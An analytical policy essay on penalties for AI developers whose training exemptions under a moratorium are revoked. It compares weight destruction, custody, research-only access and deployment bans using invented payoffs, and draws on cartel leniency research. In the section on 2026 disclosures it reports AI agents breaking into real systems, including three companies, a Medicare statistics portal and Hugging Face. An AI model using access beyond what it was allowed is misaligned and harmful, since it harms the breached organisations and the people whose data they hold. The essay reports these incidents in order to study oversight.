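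If the example developer showed its unfinished model to nobody outside the company, the model's saved answers are in the company's own test records and internal tools, and a destruction order can cover them. The authority would still want some of the test records as evidence, so inspectors could take a copy of those and have the developer erase the rest. If customers had used an early version, the order would not cover any answers they had saved.

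## How each rule changes what developers do

Inspectors may never find a hidden copy of the weights, so how well a rule works depends heavily on whether the developer wants to hide one. The developer will also know the rule before it rents any chips, so the rule may affect its decisions long before its exemption ends.

To compare the rules, suppose the finished example model is worth 100 to its developer, in millions of dollars or any other unit. If the authority revokes the exemption, the developer keeps nothing under destruction. It keeps 15 under research-only access because it can learn from the findings. It keeps 30 under sealed custody with a chance of getting the weights back, and 50 under a deployment ban that allows internal use. All these values are invented, as are the costs, fines and detection rates in the calculations below.

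### Applying for the exemption

Suppose a project costs 70, including staff and data. A developer that sees a 10% chance of revocation expects the model to be worth between 90 and 95, depending on the rule, so it applies for the exemption under any of them. At a 40% chance of revocation, it expects the model to be worth 60 under destruction, 66 under research-only access, 72 under sealed custody and 80 under a deployment ban, so it would apply only under sealed custody or a deployment ban.

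A harsh rule therefore keeps out developers that expect to lose their permission. Some of them plan to break the rules, but others are honest and can't predict what an unusual model will do. Wilf-Townsend similarly argues that if a deletion order could make OpenAI lose its models over a single unlawfully used blog post, nobody sensible would invest in such models, even if they greatly benefited society.

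A mild revocation rule attracts the wrong applicants. A company that mainly wants a model to write its own code could apply to train a medical one, and would lose nothing it cared about if it were banned from selling the model. Sealed custody attracts anyone who expects the moratorium to end soon, since it would preserve their head start. Research-only access suits applicants who care more about studying the model than selling it, which is probably the least worrying of these motives.

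### Nearing the limits

Suppose the developer has used 4.9×10^24 of its 5×10^24 FLOP. If the authority erases models when exemptions lapse, the developer has a few weeks to use this model before losing it. In less than six days, a thousand chips could produce 25 billion tokens of answers for training another model.

The developer also has little reason to stop at the limit if the authority would erase the model either way. Continuing past 5×10^24 FLOP adds only the risk of a fine, since the developer would lose the model anyway. Treating a lapse more mildly than a breach gives the developer something to lose by overrunning.

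Under sealed custody, a finished model is worth more than an unfinished one, so the developer may put off any test that could lead to a pause. Under research-only access, the developer's staff may rush to run their own experiments while they can still use the model freely. A deployment ban lets the developer keep using the model internally, which is the ban's weakness but also the reason it creates the least pressure to hurry.

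### Finding a problem that must be reported

Suppose the developer finishes the model and its own testers then discover that it can help to design pathogens. The permit requires a report. Assume that an honest report always leads to revocation but never to a fine. If the developer hides the finding, inspectors discover it 40% of the time, and the developer then loses the model and pays a fine of 50. Concealment is worth:

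0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40

With a fine of 100, concealment is worth only 20.

| Rule | Kept after an honest report | Does reporting pay with a fine of 50? | With a fine of 100? | Fine above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 0 | No | No | 150 |
| Research-only access | 15 | No | No | 112.5 |
| Sealed custody with a chance of return | 30 | No | Yes | 75 |
| Deployment ban with internal use | 50 | Yes | Yes | 25 |

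Better detection can also make reporting the better choice for developers. With the fine at 50, developers do better by reporting under destruction only if inspectors discover more than two-thirds of concealed problems, compared with a third under the deployment ban.

A report also doesn't have to lead to revocation. If the authority lets the developer fix the problem and keep its exemption in half of all cases, an honest report is worth 50 to the developer even under destruction, compared with 40 for concealing the problem. So an authority could keep the harshest rule and still hear about problems, as long as it examines each report before revoking an exemption.

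A developer can also avoid finding problems by not looking for them. Searching can be expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50,000 terabytes of data for misbehaviour by its AI agents. A developer that could lose its model over whatever it found would save money by not searching. The permit must therefore specify which tests the developer has to run, and inspectors should run some themselves.

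### The cost of rewarding a confession

Whatever a developer keeps after a breach makes the breach more attractive. Suppose a developer can train with approved techniques and get a model worth 45, or use a forbidden technique and get one worth 100. If it uses the forbidden technique, it will then report or conceal the breach, whichever is worth more to it.

| Rule | Value of the breach with a fine of 50 | With a fine of 100 |
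|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 40 | 20 |
| Research-only access | 40 | 20 |
| Sealed custody with a chance of return | 40 | 30 |
| Deployment ban with internal use | 50 | 50 |

Under the first three rules, the developer sticks to approved techniques, because obeying earns it 45, which is more than it can expect from using the forbidden technique. Under the deployment ban, it uses the forbidden technique, reports itself the next day and comes out 5 ahead. Raising the fine doesn't help, since a developer that confesses never pays it.

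The authority can leave a confessing developer some value without weakening deterrence, as long as it leaves no more than concealment would have been worth, because a developer that breaks the rules can expect that much anyway. With a fine of 50, the ideal amount is just over 40. The authority could combine a deployment ban, which leaves the developer 50, with a reduced fine of 9. The developer would keep 41, which is more than it could expect from concealment but less than it would get by obeying the rules.

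Instead of preserving the weights, the authority could destroy the pathogen model and repay 41 of the developer's costs. The developer would have the same incentive to report, and there would be no weights left to steal. A full refund, however, would make developers careless about what they train. Repayment is easy to defend if nobody broke a rule, but much harder to defend if the developer used a forbidden technique.

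### What cartel cases show

Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. In the United States and elsewhere, they treat companies that confess early more leniently. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) notes that theory alone doesn't settle whether this helps. He tested a model of cartel behaviour on all US cartel charges over 20 years, and the results were consistent with leniency improving both deterrence and detection. But undetected cartels don't appear in that data, so he had to infer their behaviour from the cartels that were discovered.

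*The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) studied when companies confessed to taking part in cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014. After the Commission revised its leniency programme in 2002, companies confessed at a higher rate before any investigation had begun. The start of an investigation did not change the confession rate in the market under investigation, but it raised the rate in other markets where one of the same companies was also colluding.

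These results suggest that the terms of leniency affect how early companies come forward. The most important result for a moratorium, though, comes from a laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues. When the first member to report got immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of detecting them on its own. Participants seemed to avoid colluding because they feared that a partner would report them.

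Leniency will probably work less well on a developer that conceals a dangerous test result than on a cartel, because the developer has no partner who might confess first. The closest substitutes are the people and companies who know what happened, such as employees, outside testers and the owner of the data centre. Rewards for whistleblowers would give the developer some of a cartel member's fear of being reported.

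Leniency also encourages developers to confess to minor breaches. A developer could report a late form and a miscounted chip to look honest while hiding a forbidden training technique. Developers should therefore receive leniency only for the breaches they report.

### Early and late disclosure in 2026

AI companies had incidents to disclose in 2026. None risked losing a model by disclosing them, so these cases are better evidence about delayed disclosure than about the fear of having a model destroyed.

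The clearest comparison involves Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. In late July it told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached real systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed this separately and that Google was last. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, which Google confirmed only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026). Google said the hacks didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm.

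By then, Google was one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It could have disclosed earlier without being the first. All four companies had heard from the same tester at about the same time, so when each one disclosed depended largely on its own judgement of what deserved disclosure. A permit that let developers decide what to disclose would get equally uneven results.

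In the other case, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
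| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff of the agency that runs Medicare see the email in a daily check |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

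Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The calculation above would not predict a report in that situation, since concealment looked fairly safe. But OpenAI found the breach in a review begun after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. With one incident already public, OpenAI had reason to expect questions about others. This resembles Zhou's finding that an investigation in one market leads to confessions in another, although it is a single case.

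Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable. The government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Another developer could conclude that it should report sooner, or that once it is late, it would do better to stay silent.

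*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the hack. The office may well have been right about the quality of the report, but companies may report less if they see that a report they perhaps didn't have to make led to an investigation.

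### Deadlines

A reporting deadline removes some of the developer's discretion. Fischer and Presta list several deadlines in American state laws for reporting "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027. The definition is narrow, and none of the known cases of AI agents breaking out has clearly met it.

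If a 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have missed it by 26 days. It would have missed a 15-day limit by two weeks.

Much of a rule's effect depends on when its deadline starts to run. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised Singapore that the company would alert affected organisations immediately once it was confident an incident had occurred. But he didn't commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He said some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to be told at once.

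A developer decides for itself when it is confident, so a moratorium should set reporting deadlines that run from an event the developer can't postpone, such as a failed test that the software records automatically. The developer could then have to send a two-line notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later. OpenAI's reporting framework, published six days after it emailed Australia, works somewhat like this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", but OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

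### Receiving the revocation

Once the authority has revoked the exemption, the developer can obey or hide a copy and use it secretly. Suppose the secret use is worth 40, since the developer can't sell the model openly. Inspectors again find the copy 40% of the time, and the developer then pays a fine of 50 and loses whatever the rule had let it keep.

| Rule | What hiding a copy adds, on average |
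|---|---|
| Destruction | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = +4 |
| Research-only access | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × (50 + 15) = −2 |
| Sealed custody with a chance of return | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × (50 + 30) = −8 |

Hiding a copy is worthwhile only under destruction, because a developer that has already lost its model risks only the fine. Under sealed custody, it could also lose its chance of getting the model back. A deployment ban that allows internal use gives the developer most of what a hidden copy would, so it is more likely to stretch the meaning of "internal", for instance by sharing the model with a partner company.

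Destruction and sealed custody give developers a reason to delay, because they keep the weights while the dispute continues. Research-only access requires the developer's help for longer, because outsiders will struggle to use undocumented code. A developer with no stake in the research has little reason to explain the code.

If the authority will return the weights once certain conditions are met, the developer will work to meet them. Finke expects the same under treaties in general, where companies with money at stake would put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever the condition was meant to achieve. If the example model will be returned once it passes a safety test, its developer will study the test, so the authority should keep some of it secret.

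### Do deletion orders deter anyone?

The American deletion orders are the best place to look for evidence that destruction deters developers, but the works discussed here argue that it does without measuring the effect. In 2023, CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* quoted several people who expected the orders to work. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said fines meant nothing to the largest companies, whereas "the data and the models are where the money is". Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center hoped the orders would make companies keep better track of their data. The article offers these informed opinions but no comparison of how companies behaved before and after the orders.

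Wilf-Townsend argues that letting companies keep their models will do too little to deter unlawful training unless the law also imposes larger fines. A model made unlawfully has value in itself and can also help its owner train the next one. He says a fine could in principle be large enough to deter as well as deletion does. He also accepts that penalties should rise when many offenders escape detection, but only if they stay in some proportion to the harm.

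*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) shows why deletion deters some wrongdoers and not others. Cambridge Analytica deceived people in order to build a model, so losing the model defeated the purpose of the deception. Rite Aid used face recognition that other companies had developed, and its business wasn't building models from customers' photos, so the deletion part of its order hardly affected it.

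A developer that broke a moratorium would usually be in Cambridge Analytica's position, because it would have broken the rules to get a better model. But a data centre owner that secretly supplied undeclared chips would be in Rite Aid's position. Erasing somebody else's model wouldn't hurt the owner, so the authority would need a different penalty, such as taking the chips.

### Why a regulator may not carry out its threat

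A penalty deters developers only if they expect the authority to use it, and officials may hesitate to order destruction. They can't reverse it if they are wrong, and they may have to explain the decision to hospitals that were about to use the model. Under the MIRI draft, the officials' superiors would also answer to the United States and China, one of which might be the developer's home country.

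Suppose that when inspectors catch a concealed problem, the authority imposes the fine of 50 but takes the model only half the time. The developer's average payoff from getting caught is then zero, because the half chance of keeping a model worth 100 offsets the fine. This raises the value of concealment from 40 to 60, so reporting is no longer the better choice under any of the four rules.

The FTC's record fits this worry to some extent. Wilf-Townsend notes that the agency let Amazon keep its models and apparently didn't seek deletion from the game maker Cognosphere, although it alleged that Cognosphere had collected some data unlawfully. None of the orders he lists made a company erase a large general-purpose model. He thinks deletion was plausibly proportionate where the agency used it, so the record may reflect good judgement more than timidity. Either way, a developer with a very valuable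 model could reasonably doubt that it would be the first made to delete one.

If every recorded breach led to destruction, inspectors might also leave minor ones out of their reports. A milder penalty can deter developers more if the authority uses it more consistently. For a model worth 100, a 90% chance of a penalty of 40 is an expected loss of 36, while a 20% chance of losing the model is an expected loss of only 20.

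### Terms agreed before training

Many of these problems are smaller if the permit sets the consequences of revocation in advance. The developer can then take them into account when it applies, and officials will find it easier to enforce agreed terms than to choose a punishment.

The permit should treat an exemption that lapses more mildly than one revoked for a violation, so that a developer near its limit has a reason to stop. But a developer that has secretly broken the rules could then hurry to finish, let the exemption lapse and claim the milder treatment. The authority would therefore need the power to reopen the case for some years, and the developer would have to keep its logs for that long.

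A cash deposit can provide much of the incentive to report problems that would otherwise have to come from the rule on weights. It also secures the money in advance, since an authority can't collect much of a fine from a bankrupt company, as Cambridge Analytica was by the time of its order. Suppose the developer deposits 200 before training and loses all of it if inspectors catch it concealing a problem. Concealment is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A developer that reports promptly gets the deposit back, so its payoff is 0 even if the authority erases the model. Reporting is therefore better for the developer than concealment under all four rules, and the authority can decide what to do with the weights according to how dangerous they are.

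The penalty for a late report has to stay fairly small. Under a destruction rule with this deposit, a developer that has missed the deadline will still come forward if the penalty is less than 20, but will do better to keep quiet if it is more.

At 5% interest, a deposit as large as 200 costs the developer 10 a year, a tenth of what the model is worth. A large company could afford that, but a university or hospital probably couldn't, and exemptions are meant to allow medical models, among others. A government could guarantee the deposit for such applicants, but they would then have less of their own money at risk.

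The permit could also require the developer to deposit copies of the model with a custodian. Before training starts, the developer can deposit only the random starting weights, the code and the data, but it can set up its software to send the custodian an encrypted copy of each later checkpoint as it is saved. On the day of revocation, the authority could order the developer to erase everything, and the custodian would still have a copy in case of an appeal. Officials would probably be more willing to give this order because they could reverse it. The developer would also gain less by stalling, since inspectors would already have the evidence.

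This requires an extra copy of every exempted model, including the many that never cause trouble. If the authority has exempted 20 runs and each deposited copy has an independent 2% chance of escaping in a year, the chance that at least one escapes that year is 33%. The custodian should therefore erase a deposit soon after a run ends without a dispute. For a model that might design pathogens, the extra copy may be a bigger risk than an official who hesitates.
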